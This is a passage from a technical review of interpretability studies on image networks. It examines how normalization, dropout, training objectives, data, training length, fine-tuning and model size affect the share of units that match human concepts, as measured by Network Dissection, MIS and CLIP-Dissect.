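The learning rate could also matter. Engineers often raise it when they add batch normalization, and the description of the test does not give the rates. Higher learning rates produced more monosemantic neurons in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, which suggests that a higher rate would raise the count. But those networks had one small layer and artificial data, so the effect may differ in AlexNet.

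### Networks with batch normalization throughout

Despite the drop in AlexNet, networks with batch normalization can have many detectors. Of the five architectures that Zhou and colleagues compared, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 had the most unique detectors, and both use batch normalization throughout. The standard versions of the other three, AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, do not use it. Width could account for much of the difference in unique detectors, but the share of units that detect objects was also higher in ResNet than in AlexNet.

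The comparison between architectures does not contradict the controlled AlexNet test, because a ResNet without batch normalization might have even more detectors. The comparison cannot rule this out, since the architectures also differ in depth, width and the layers after the last convolution. It does show that networks with batch normalization do not always have few concept-aligned units. The AlexNet test shows only that adding batch normalization to AlexNet lowered the count in a single training run.

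### Reading units at a normalization layer

Researchers can also treat the outputs of a batch-normalization layer as units. Zimmermann and colleagues did this and found that average MIS was slightly higher in linear and convolutional layers than in normalization layers. They compared types of layer, so their result, unlike the AlexNet test, doesn't measure the effect of training a network with batch normalization.

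If a batch-normalization layer directly follows a convolution, the two should have the same MIS. The score represents a convolutional unit by its average activation over the whole image and uses these averages only to rank the images. Multiplying them all by a positive γ and adding β preserves the ranking, so the unit gets the same reference images and the same queries. A negative γ reverses the ranking, but this does not matter either. Written out, the comparison inside the MIS formula is

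s(q⁺, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺)

Swapping the strong and weak images exchanges the two positive terms with each other and the two negative terms with each other, so the total stays the same.

Results from a ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained themselves are consistent with this. A batch-normalization layer follows every convolution in ResNet-50, and the researchers saw no general difference between the two layer types in how their MIS changed during training.

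The gap across all 835 networks must then come largely from which layers each average includes. Not every network has every type of layer, and some convolutions have no batch normalization after them. In DenseNet, batch normalization comes before the convolution and acts on the combined outputs of several earlier layers. A software package may also merge the normalization with the activation function, which sets negative values to zero before the averaging over the image and can change the ranking. The gap is statistically significant because the sample is very large, but it is weak evidence that normalizing a unit makes it harder to interpret.

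Layer normalization, which is common in transformers, can change a unit's ranking of images. It calculates the mean and standard deviation across the units of a layer, separately for each input, so the scale differs from one image to the next. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 on an image where the layer's standard deviation is 1, and 3 on an image where the standard deviation is 3. Ignoring the means, the normalized activations are 2 and 1, so the order reverses. Layer-normalization units had a lower average MIS than batch-normalization units, but the two groups come mostly from different kinds of networks.

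### Units that matter to a single class

Removing units shows which classes depend on them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with VGG-16, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues did it with AlexNet and ResNet-18. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), the paper by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, was a response to Morcos and colleagues, who had reported earlier that year that units highly selective for one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units. That result had raised doubts about whether such units were worth studying.

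The two results are compatible because a unit can matter a lot to a few classes while barely affecting overall accuracy. In an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. Removing a class's five most important units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

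Taking the largest loss among 365 classes exaggerates a unit's importance, because some class will do badly by chance. The researchers therefore also removed random directions, obtained by rotating the axes, since the same exaggeration applies to them. Removing single units caused larger losses than removing random directions, both in AlexNet and in ResNet-18. ResNet-18's units therefore keep a special role even though the network uses batch normalization throughout. This is compatible with the supposed rotation being partial, but not with it being complete.

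Zhou, Sun and colleagues then trained an AlexNet with batch normalization on all five convolutional layers. It was about as accurate as the baseline, but removing a unit from any convolutional layer reduced accuracy on single classes less than it did in the baseline. This is the best independent support for the 2017 result because it uses a different measure and collection of scenes. However, the studies share several researchers and the same architecture, and neither tests the effect of adding batch normalization to a modern network or removing it from one.

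### Dropout on the measured layer

The same study applied dropout to conv5, removing a random half of the layer's 256 units at each training step, in addition to the usual dropout in fc6 and fc7. The number of concept-aligned units in conv5 fell sharply. In the 2017 test, by contrast, the version with dropout only in the later layers had more object detectors than the version without dropout. The effect of dropout on a layer therefore seems to depend on whether it removes that layer's own units.

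A short calculation shows why a layer would spread a concept over many units when it keeps losing half of them. Suppose n units share a signal of strength s equally. During training, dropout doubles the surviving activations to keep the average constant, so the next layer receives s on average, with a standard deviation of

s / √n

With one unit, the random variation is as large as the signal. With 16 units, it is a quarter as large.

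A layer could spread a concept across units by making 16 copies of a bed detector, or by giving each of 16 units a small part in many concepts. Copies would lower the number of unique detectors but not the number of aligned units, because every copy still matches "bed". Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the number of aligned units dropped, which suggests that the layer mixed concepts within units.

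The removal experiment is weaker evidence here. Dropout on conv5 greatly reduced the largest loss on a single class for all units, but this is almost guaranteed in a network trained with half of the layer missing. It would happen whether the units were copies of one another or mixed concepts. The count from Network Dissection is more informative because the method scores each unit with the full layer in place. Accuracy was also 2% lower than in the baseline, so part of the drop could be because the network learned its task less well.

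In conv4, individual units became more important to individual classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues interpret this as compensation for the change in conv5. If conv4 also gained concept-aligned units, the decline across the whole network would be smaller than the decline in conv5 suggests.

### Selectivity for a class and alignment with a concept

Studies of batch normalization and dropout often measure class selectivity instead of concept alignment. For unit i and class k, Zhou, Sun and colleagues define it as

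select(i, k) = (m_k − m_other) / (m_k + m_other)

where m_k is the unit's average activation on images of class k and m_other is its average on images of all other classes. A unit's selectivity is its highest value over all classes. It is 1 if only one class activates the unit and 0 if every class activates it equally.

Classes are the categories the network is trained to predict, such as "bedroom", while concepts can be anything visible in the image. A perfect sky detector would have a selectivity of only 0.34 if sky appeared in every image of 182 of the 365 scene classes and the unit were equally active on all those images. Its IoU with "sky" could still be high, provided sky covers a suitable share of the pixels. Conversely, a unit that responds to one class through a texture with no name would have high selectivity but no label.

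High selectivity does not make a unit a good class detector either, because averaging over the other classes hides many of its responses. A unit that is equally active on 37 of the 365 classes and inactive on the rest still scores 0.82. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit that is active on 10% of the images of one class and 0.1% of all other images has a selectivity of 0.98 if all its activations are equally strong. Yet it misses 90% of the images of its own class, and only about 9% of the images that activate it belong to that class.

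Real units have the same problem. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several measures on a large set of AlexNet units and finds that this kind of selectivity measure gives misleadingly high estimates. The most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

The two measures are still related. In AlexNet, removing a unit with higher selectivity or higher IoU tended to cause a larger loss on some single class, although the relation was weaker for IoU. Zhou, Sun and colleagues say this is because concept-aligned units contribute to many classes. A bed detector, for example, helps with bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so its importance is spread across those classes.

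They also tried to predict which class would suffer most if each unit were removed. A simple statistical model trained on the units of three AlexNets made predictions for the 512 conv5 units of two others. It was right for 38.7% of the units when it used their IoU with every concept and 38.1% when it used their selectivity for every class, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. The gap between the two methods is only three units out of 512, but the researchers conclude that concept alignment performs better.

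## Training objective, training data and training length

Most of the image networks discussed so far learned from photographs that people had labelled. In self-supervised training, a network instead learns without human labels by predicting one part of its data from another. In colorization, for example, the network predicts a photograph's colours from a black-and-white version. In puzzle solving, a program cuts a photograph into tiles and shuffles them, and the network predicts where each tile belongs. A network that colours lawns green and skies blue may have learned to recognise grass and sky, and engineers can reuse its layers for other tasks.

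### Twelve self-supervised networks

Zhou and colleagues ran Network Dissection on 12 self-supervised networks, each trained on a different task. Eleven were AlexNets or close variants, and the twelfth used the VGG design. The tasks included colorizing images, solving puzzles, filling in a missing part of an image, putting video frames in order, and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame.

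The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. An AlexNet trained on labelled scenes from Places365 had more unique detectors than any of them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a self-supervised task is a much weaker source of interpretable concepts than a large labelled dataset.

The training task also affected which detectors appeared. Networks trained to predict sounds or solve puzzles had some object and part detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars helps a network predict sounds, and that solving puzzles requires fitting the parts of objects together. Textures may be enough for colorization.

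The colorization network had almost no colour detectors, probably because its input contains no colour. A unit could still match "green" indirectly by responding to grass. But a unit counts as a detector of an average colour only if about three quarters of its active region falls on that colour, and few indirect matches would be that good.

### Scene labels, object labels and captions

Among networks trained with labels, those trained on Places had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made up of several objects. For example, a network that detects stoves, sinks and cupboards can recognise a kitchen more easily. ImageNet's classes are mostly single objects, and many of them differ only in detail.

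Training on captions can also produce object detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each. A second network used the ResNet-18's features to write a sentence about each image. Many object detectors emerged in the last convolutional layer, although the training used no class labels. Zhou and colleagues do not report a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet or Places for comparison, so the result does not establish whether captions produce more detectors than class labels do.

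The advantage of scene training depends partly on the measure. In both AlexNet and ResNet-152, training on scenes (Places) produced detectors for more unique objects than training on ImageNet did, but the share of units that detected objects was higher in AlexNet and lower in ResNet-152. If units vary independently, the difference in share is more than three standard errors in AlexNet and almost three in ResNet-152, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal.

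### What the concept list adds to the gap

Broden gives networks trained on scenes an advantage. All of its scene labels, and many of its object and part labels, come from ADE, a collection of annotated scene photographs. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) found in *CLIP-Dissect* that 267 of the 365 classes in Places365 have their own label in Broden, but that Broden lacks the ImageNet class labels. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog breeds and 59 of bird species, and a network with a perfect unit for each of these 177 classes would gain at most two unique detectors from them, "dog" and "bird".

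*CLIP-Dissect* describes a method that avoids a fixed list of labelled images. It uses CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, to estimate how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image. A unit's label is the word t with the highest score

sim(t, B) = log p(t | B) − λ · log p(t)

where B stands for the images that activate the unit most, p(t | B) measures how well the word fits them all, and p(t) measures how well it fits the images of the layer's units in general. The second term penalises words that would suit almost any unit, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the method gives more weight to images that activate the unit more strongly and ignores all but the top 100.

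With this vocabulary, 77.8% of units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a label above the method's cutoff, compared with 69.7% in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Oikarinen and Weng chose the cutoff so that labels above it had an average rating of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This order reverses Network Dissection's ranking by unique detectors, but the vocabulary may not be the cause. The two networks differ in size as well as training data. The percentages are also shares of aligned units rather than counts of unique detectors, and by that measure ImageNet training was already ahead in ResNet-152 with Broden's own labels. Crowd workers who rated the labels from 1 to 5 gave the two networks nearly the same average across five layers, 3.60 for the scene network and 3.53 for the object network, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen labels.

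A fair test would train one architecture on each dataset and count the distinct labels its units receive from an open vocabulary. Until someone runs that test, it is unknown how much of the scene networks' lead in unique detectors comes from Broden.

### Why the early self-supervised networks lagged

The concept list is a less convincing explanation for the shortage of object detectors in self-supervised networks. Broden names 584 objects and only 47 textures, yet texture detectors dominated. Its texture labels cover whole images, so a unit that responds to a repeated pattern can match a texture without following an outline. This could add some texture detectors, but it would not remove object detectors, except where an object unit happened to match a texture better.

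The early self-supervised networks also did much worse than supervised ones in a test that did not use Broden. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to sort images from three other datasets, two of scenes and one of objects. A linear classifier can use information that is spread across many units, so the lower accuracy of the self-supervised networks seems to reflect less usable information about scenes and objects in that layer, and not only a poor match between concepts and single units.

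*UniMoCo* (2021) builds on MoCo, a contrastive method. Contrastive training makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and rewards the network for representing them similarly to each other and differently from other photographs. UniMoCo can also use class labels for none, some or all of the photographs.

Network Dissection found more concept detectors in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained with the contrastive method and no labels than in one trained on all the labels with the usual classification loss. Adding labels to the contrastive method generally raised the number further.

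| Training of the ResNet-50 | Labels used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual classification loss | all | fewest detectors of the three |
| UniMoCo | none | more detectors |
| UniMoCo | all | most detectors |

The first and last rows use the same labels, so the difference between them must come from the training objective. The last two rows use the same method, and labels help but aren't necessary. This suggests that the 12 earlier networks had few object detectors mainly because their tasks were weak. The contrastive method may do better because telling individual photographs apart requires information about everything in them, while classification rewards only what separates the classes.

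These results count all detectors. *UniMoCo* also counts unique detectors, but treats the total as informative because one unit can detect several concepts and Network Dissection normally keeps only each unit's best match. A total that includes every match could rise because each unit responds to more concepts, which would not make the units easier to understand. If the supervised network learned ImageNet's classes, its total would also leave out detectors for any classes that Broden doesn't label.

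### Scoring a whole representation

The broadest comparison of later self-supervised methods does not score units at all. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, asked whether a network groups images in ways that people can describe. They recorded each image's full list of activations, called its feature vector, and sorted the vectors into 1,000 clusters of similar images. They then trained a linear model to predict an image's cluster from a list of the concepts in the image. The score depends on how much the concepts reveal about the cluster:

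information = H(cluster) − H(cluster | concepts)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With 1,000 equally common clusters, the uncertainty is about 10 bits. If the concepts narrow the choice to 10 equally likely clusters, about 3.3 bits remain, so the concepts supply two thirds of the information. The published score is a normalized version, shown in the table on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ordinary probes predict concepts from activations. Reverse probing predicts activations from concepts, which gives credit for combinations of concepts. For example, two clusters from a MoCo network both contained French horns, and an ImageNet label alone could not describe the difference between them. They became easier to tell apart when the list of concepts included "person".

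| Network | Accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet | Reverse-probing score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v1 | 60.6% | 55.9 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (200 epochs) | 67.7% | 64.8 |
| ResNet-50, PCL-v2 | 67.6% | 68.9 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 75.3% | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v3 | 74.6% | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, supervised | not given | 83.2 |
| Vision transformer, MoCo-v3 | 76.7% | 79.1 |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 78.2% | 81.5 |
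| Vision transformer, supervised | not given | 94.4 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of an image, without comparing it with other images. PCL-v2 also groups images into clusters during training.

The later versions of MoCo close much of the gap to the supervised ResNet-50 and depend less on texture. Adding texture concepts to a linear model that already had the ImageNet labels raised the score by 1.04 points for MoCo-v1, by 0.43 for MoCo-v2 and not at all for MoCo-v3. This fits the idea that the many texture detectors in the earliest networks came from weak tasks. Adding scene concepts raised the score by 2.92 points for MoCo-v1 but only 0.32 for MoCo-v3, so MoCo-v3's clusters follow ImageNet's classes closely, even though it was trained without the labels.

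The remaining gap is partly due to the test itself, since its list of concepts includes the 1,000 ImageNet classes that the supervised networks learned to separate. The test may also favour methods that cluster images during training, because it starts by clustering images. PCL-v2 scored four points higher than MoCo-v2 at almost the same classification accuracy, and Laina and colleagues report that clustering methods generally did better than expected from their accuracy.

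A more basic limitation is that reverse probing cannot tell whether concepts match single units. It clusters feature vectors by the distance between them, and rotating the axes with a matrix Q leaves every distance unchanged:

‖Qa − Qb‖ = ‖a − b‖

Rotating AlexNet's conv5 removed 80% of its unique detectors, but it would not change the reverse-probing score, apart from small differences between clustering runs. The rise in this score from MoCo-v1 to MoCo-v3 is therefore evidence that the representation as a whole became easier to describe, but the share of concept-aligned units could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

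### Single units in later networks

Studies that label single units in newer networks often can't show which training method produces a larger share of units that match concepts. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies CLIP-Dissect to 12 layers of 768 neurons in each of several vision transformers. It sets the cutoff at each layer's average similarity score, so that every layer has a comparable number of labelled neurons. This makes the kinds of concepts easier to compare, but it removes most differences in the share of neurons that match a concept. If every score in one network were twice as high as in another, the same share of neurons would pass the cutoff in both.

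A fixed cutoff avoids this problem. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) keeps units whose alignment with a text label is at least 0.025 and compares how their labels divide into categories. In the last layer of a version of ResNet-50, 146 units matched kinds of dog, while insects, food and birds had 31 to 34 units each. Researchers could use these counts to compare training objectives directly if the counts also included units with no label.

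The share of units that match human concepts is also hard to measure in CLIP-trained networks. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) labels the first 512 of 2,048 units in the last layer of a CLIP ResNet-50 and finds some that respond to specific written words or to text about one subject, such as video games. An older method labelled more than 175 of these units "text", while the new one used that label about 50 times and gave others more specific labels. Network Dissection would miss such distinctions because Broden's six categories do not include the meaning of written words. CLIP-Dissect could detect them, but it would use one CLIP network to score another, and shared training data might make the labels fit better than they would for an equally interpretable network trained differently.

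Zimmermann and colleagues included CLIP-trained and adversarially trained networks in their human study, but the study's score does not identify concepts. None of these studies reports the share of units that match human concepts in masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. The most similar network in the Network Dissection comparison is the one that fills in missing parts of an image.

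### How detectors appear during training

Zhou and colleagues saved copies of an AlexNet while training it to classify Places205 scenes, then ran Network Dissection on the conv5 layer of each copy. Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 training steps, and their number then grew. At 256 images per step, 10,000 steps cover 2.56 million images, or just over one pass through the dataset.

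Some units settled much earlier, including one that detected snowy mountains after only 2,446 steps, about a quarter of a pass through the training data. Others changed concept during training. For example, two units first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units generally start as texture or material detectors and then turn into object detectors.

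*Concept-Monitor* (2023) tracked the units of a ResNet-18 as it trained on Places365 by placing their labels on a map where similar concepts lie close together. The units began in one cluster and moved apart towards their final concepts. This agrees with La Rosa and colleagues' finding that the units of untrained networks share a few default labels. However, a unit's path on the map depended on the labelling method. For example, Network Dissection labelled one unit as an amphitheatre detector where a texture was expected.

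### A score that falls as accuracy rises

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and tracked its machine interpretability score (MIS). The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. After one epoch the average MIS had jumped to about 0.93, mostly because of gains in the later layers. It then fell for the rest of training while accuracy rose.

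A score of 0.93 is higher than the average score of any of the 835 fully trained networks in the same study, which ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. By this measure, a ResNet-50 trained on each photograph only once is easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the highest-scoring of the 835, although GoogLeNet would be the better choice for classifying images.

Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors that quickly improve its accuracy, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to understand. For example, a simple unit that responds to blue helps the network identify fish. They looked at units whose scores fell sharply between the second epoch and the last, and the images that activated those units fitted this explanation.

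The AlexNet and ResNet-50 results can both be true because Network Dissection counts different named concepts above a cutoff, while MIS is high for any pattern that is easy to see. A unit that responds to blue makes the two-choice task easy, since one test image is blue and the other isn't. But all the colour units in a layer can add at most 11 unique detectors to the Network Dissection count.

An invented layer of 100 units illustrates how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

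| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour units, each with an MIS of 0.95 | 90 | 0 |
| Object detectors, each with an MIS of 0.95 | 0 | 40, covering 25 objects |
| Units with no clear pattern, each with an MIS of 0.75 | 10 | 60 |
| Average MIS | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Unique detectors | at most 11 | 25 |

The layer gains at least 14 unique detectors, while its average MIS falls by 0.10. The aligned share could rise or fall. If all 90 colour units passed the IoU cutoff, the share would fall from 90% to 40%. But the cutoff is so strict for common colours that most of these units might fail it, and then the share would rise.

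The drop in MIS doesn't necessarily mean that units mix unrelated concepts later in training. DreamSim compares whole photographs, so if a unit learns to respond to a small detail, such as the shape of an ear, its strongest images might have little else in common and its score could fall. Some units probably do become polysemantic as the network learns to separate 1,000 classes, but we can't tell how many from the average score.

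Other differences between the two experiments could also contribute. The AlexNet learned to classify scenes and the ResNet-50 objects, and the AlexNet curve covers only conv5, while the MIS curve averages over the whole network. Running both measures on the same saved copies of one network would remove these differences. Counting colour and object units separately would show whether MIS falls at the same time as the number of colour units.

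Training length affects self-supervised networks unevenly. Laina and colleagues found that MoCo-v2's reverse-probing score rose from 64.8 to 69.0 between 200 and 800 epochs. With longer training, the score of DeepCluster-v2, which clusters images during training, fell from 70.9 to 69.4, although its classification accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.2%. More training can therefore improve a network's accuracy without making its groups of images easier to describe, even on a measure that does not favour simple colours.

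### Moving a trained network to new data

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained network on a different dataset. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet, then compared the labels of the conv5 units before and after. When the network went from ImageNet to Places, 139 of the 256 units (54.3%, though the paper reports 54.4%) kept their concept. In the other direction, 135 units (52.7%) did.

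The units that changed concepts in the move to Places usually kept part of their old pattern. Zhou and colleagues sorted these 117 units by what their old and new concepts had in common.

| What the two concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colour | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

During fine-tuning for scene classification, one unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and was labeled "white" and "crystalline" in between. Two other dog units became detectors of horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as pastures. When a network was fine-tuned on ImageNet instead, several units became dog detectors. Fine-tuning evidently adapts existing detectors where it can, which may help explain why it reached nearly the same accuracy as training from scratch in less time.

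The 139 units that kept their concept and the 117 that changed add up to all 256, so the comparison apparently labels every unit, although only about 40% of conv5 units in a similar AlexNet passed the usual cutoff. A tiny change in IoU can change the top concept of a weakly matched unit, so units with clear concepts may have kept them more often than the overall rate of 54%. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many labels would change if training continued on the original dataset, so it is unclear how many of the changes came from the new data.

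The number of unique object detectors also fell slowly when the Places network was fine-tuned on ImageNet. When the ImageNet network was fine-tuned on Places, the number dropped at first and then kept rising. The architecture stayed the same and each network was compared with its own earlier state, so this is better evidence for an effect of training data than a comparison of separately trained networks. Broden's labels still give scene training an advantage in this comparison.

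## Model size and accuracy in vision networks

Like a wider layer, a larger network could have cleaner units because it has more of them, so fewer features have to share each one. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this idea in a 2023 study with human participants. They had another reason to expect scale to help, because earlier work had found that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. The units in those networks might therefore also respond to features that people recognise.

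Neither argument guarantees an improvement, because a larger network can also use its extra units to learn more features. If a layer of 500 units stores 1,000 features and a layer of 2,000 units stores 4,000, both have two features per unit. Increasing size makes units more likely to match a single concept only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of units.

### Nine networks judged by people

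The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), to ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. The others were WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201, three versions of ResNet-50 and two of ViT-B, a vision transformer. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network for the two-choice image task. The main results use the 76,000 responses, out of 133,310, that passed the checks for attention and reliability.

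With natural photographs as reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and few differences between networks were significant. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks did not have higher human interpretability scores, and neither did those whose decisions were most like people's.

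As with depth, the study could have missed a small effect of size. In the pilot, the standard deviation between units was 0.15, so an average over 84 units has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a difference between two networks has a standard error of 2.3. Nine networks form 36 pairs, and after a correction for that many comparisons, a gap has to be roughly seven points to count as significant. If each doubling of size added one point, GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B would differ by less than four points, and the study would probably miss the difference. The researchers considered only differences of ten points or more practically relevant, and they found none that large.

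### Pairs that vary one factor

Some of the nine networks form pairs that differ mainly in one respect.

| Pair | Intended difference | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 | width at equal depth | number of parameters |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 | about 1 million ImageNet photographs or 400 million LAION images | labels or captions as the training signal |
| ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B | the same | the same |
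| ResNet-50 and robust ResNet-50 | ordinary or adversarial training | little |

The first pair, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, comes closest to testing size alone. WideResNet-50 doubles the inner width of each block, raising the parameter count from about 26 million to 69 million in the standard designs. The extra width did not make its units noticeably easier for people to interpret.

The CLIP pairs are a weaker test of dataset size because the networks trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, also had a different training task. If more data made units cleaner and training on captions made them less clean, the two effects could cancel out. Finding no practically relevant difference therefore does not show that the amount of data has no effect.

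Adversarial training did change one result. It trains a network on images with small alterations chosen to make it fail, so that such alterations affect it less. With natural reference images, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was no easier to interpret. With synthetic ones, it scored significantly higher than every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet. (The researchers left the vision transformers out of this condition because no accepted method existed for making such images for them.)

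This is probably because the optimization that creates synthetic images can activate an ordinary network's units with patterns that look like noise to people. An adversarially trained network responds less to such patterns, so its synthetic images have to contain something more visible. These images became more helpful, but people did no better with real photographs that activated the same units. Real photographs also remained more helpful than synthetic images for this network, as for the others. Adversarial training therefore improved one way of explaining units, but there is little sign that it made the units respond to clearer concepts.

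### The ranking of 835 networks

The machine interpretability score (MIS) allowed Zimmermann and colleagues to compare a much larger set of 835 networks in 2024. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet again had the highest.

The human study covered only the last layers of each building block, which might have favoured GoogLeNet. That cannot explain GoogLeNet's high ranking in the machine comparison, which included nearly all layers. The ranking also does not depend on using the easiest test images. When the researchers took images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles of each unit's activations, GoogLeNet still ranked above the other eight networks of the human study, and ConvNeXt and the two vision transformers still ranked lowest.

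The averages span only 11 points, so most pairs of these 835 networks differ by less than the human study could reliably detect. This explains why people's scores showed so few differences.

With so many networks, a negative relation between average MIS and ImageNet accuracy became visible. The study's chart gives a Pearson correlation of −0.54 and a Spearman correlation of −0.59, while its text gives −0.5 and −0.55. If the relation is linear, accuracy accounts for only 25% to 29% of the variation in average MIS between networks. Input resolution had no visible effect on MIS.

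Despite the negative correlation, an accurate network need not have a low score. The researchers list ten networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and score. The table shows eight of them. It omits the other two because their printed scores, 0.985 and 0.39, lie outside the range of all 835 averages and must be misprints. The parameter counts are those of the standard designs.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
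|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 7 million | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 million | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 26 million | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 22 million | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| ViT-B with small patches | 87 million | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 million | 86.4% | 0.870 |
| CAFormer-S36, more training data | 39 million | 86.9% | 0.870 |
| CAFormer-B36, more training data | 99 million | 88.1% | 0.864 |

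The ResNet-50 is 12 percentage points more accurate than GoogLeNet, and its average MIS is only 0.007 lower. EVA-02 small, a vision transformer, is more than 16 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, and its average MIS is 0.018 lower. A network can therefore gain most of the accuracy that separates modern networks from GoogLeNet with only a small drop in MIS.

The last two rows compare two sizes of CAFormer, a design that combines convolutions with the attention layers of transformers. Both have the same depth and training data, but the larger one has wider layers and scores 0.006 lower. CAFormer-B36 also appears twice, and the version trained on more data scores 0.006 lower. Neither pair is evidence of a trend, because the list excludes any network that another beats on both accuracy and score. The more accurate of any two networks on the list therefore always has the lower score.

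### A minority of units near chance

The best units score about equally well in all 835 networks, with a 95th percentile of MIS close to 0.95 in nearly all of them. Most of the difference between networks comes from their worst units. The researchers plotted the scores of all units for 15 networks. In those with a small or medium spread, the scores had one peak and a tail of lower values. The five with the largest spread also had a second, smaller peak just above the chance level of 0.5.

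A small calculation shows how strongly such units affect an average. If clear units have an MIS of 0.90 and near-chance units one of 0.55, a network in which a share f of the units is near chance has an average of

average MIS = 0.90 − 0.35 · f

The average is 0.90 with no near-chance units and falls to 0.80, the lowest of any network in the study, when 29% of units are near chance. The share of near-chance units could therefore account for nearly the whole range of averages, even if the other units stayed the same.

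Networks with the same average MIS can have very different shares of clear units. If a unit counted as interpretable above 0.85, a network with an average of 0.80 could have 71% interpretable units, but it would have none if every unit scored exactly 0.80. A fall in average MIS is therefore weak evidence about the share of clear units. Publishing the share of units above several cutoffs would be more informative.

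The examples also suggest that some units are near chance because of a network's unusual design, which has little to do with its size or accuracy. The four networks with the widest spread are three versions of ResMLP and one of GMixer. Instead of convolutions or attention, they combine information from different parts of an image using fully connected layers, which apply the same weights to every channel. Three of the four hard units that the researchers show come from such layers. Each neuron in these layers represents a particular mixture of image positions, so the photographs that activate it need not share any visible content.

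The averages also leave out units whose activation hardly changes over the ImageNet training set. These units make up more than 5% of the total in 22 networks, and 256 networks have none, so leaving them out would have little effect on most averages.

### Accuracy without size

The negative correlation is with accuracy, which is a poor guide to model size. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters and reaches about 72% accuracy on ImageNet, while EVA-02 small has 22 million and reaches 85.7%. Better training, more data or a newer design can make a network more accurate without adding units.

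The relation also appears when model size is fixed. In the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tracked during training, MIS fell after the first epoch while accuracy rose. If longer and better training generally lowers MIS, old networks such as GoogLeNet would rank highest partly because they learned less.

The 835 networks include two groups that could help separate the effects of size and accuracy. The first is 18 versions of the plain ResNet-50, which have the same layers and units but different training recipes and data, so a negative relation between accuracy and MIS among them could not come from size. The second is 12 sizes of RegNetY, a family of convolutional networks, which share a training recipe and range from about 3 million to 145 million parameters. A trend among these would be much better evidence about size than a correlation across all 835 networks, which differ in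 age, types of layer and training data. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* does not report either comparison, but its interactive charts show each network separately.

The 835 networks are also far from independent. They include 18 versions of ResNet-50, which provide less evidence about network design than 18 different designs would. The correlation is therefore less certain than it would be with 835 independent networks.

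### What a lower score leaves open

Neither the human study nor the machine comparison counts the units that match a named concept. A unit can closely match a concept and still have a low MIS.

Training assigns each unit in the last layer of an image classifier to one named class. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, computed MIS for this layer in many versions of GoogLeNet and found consistently low scores. They had expected high scores, since most of the images that activate such a unit should belong to its class. In the three versions they examined more closely, units for classes that the network recognised well did not score higher than the rest (all correlations were below 0.09).

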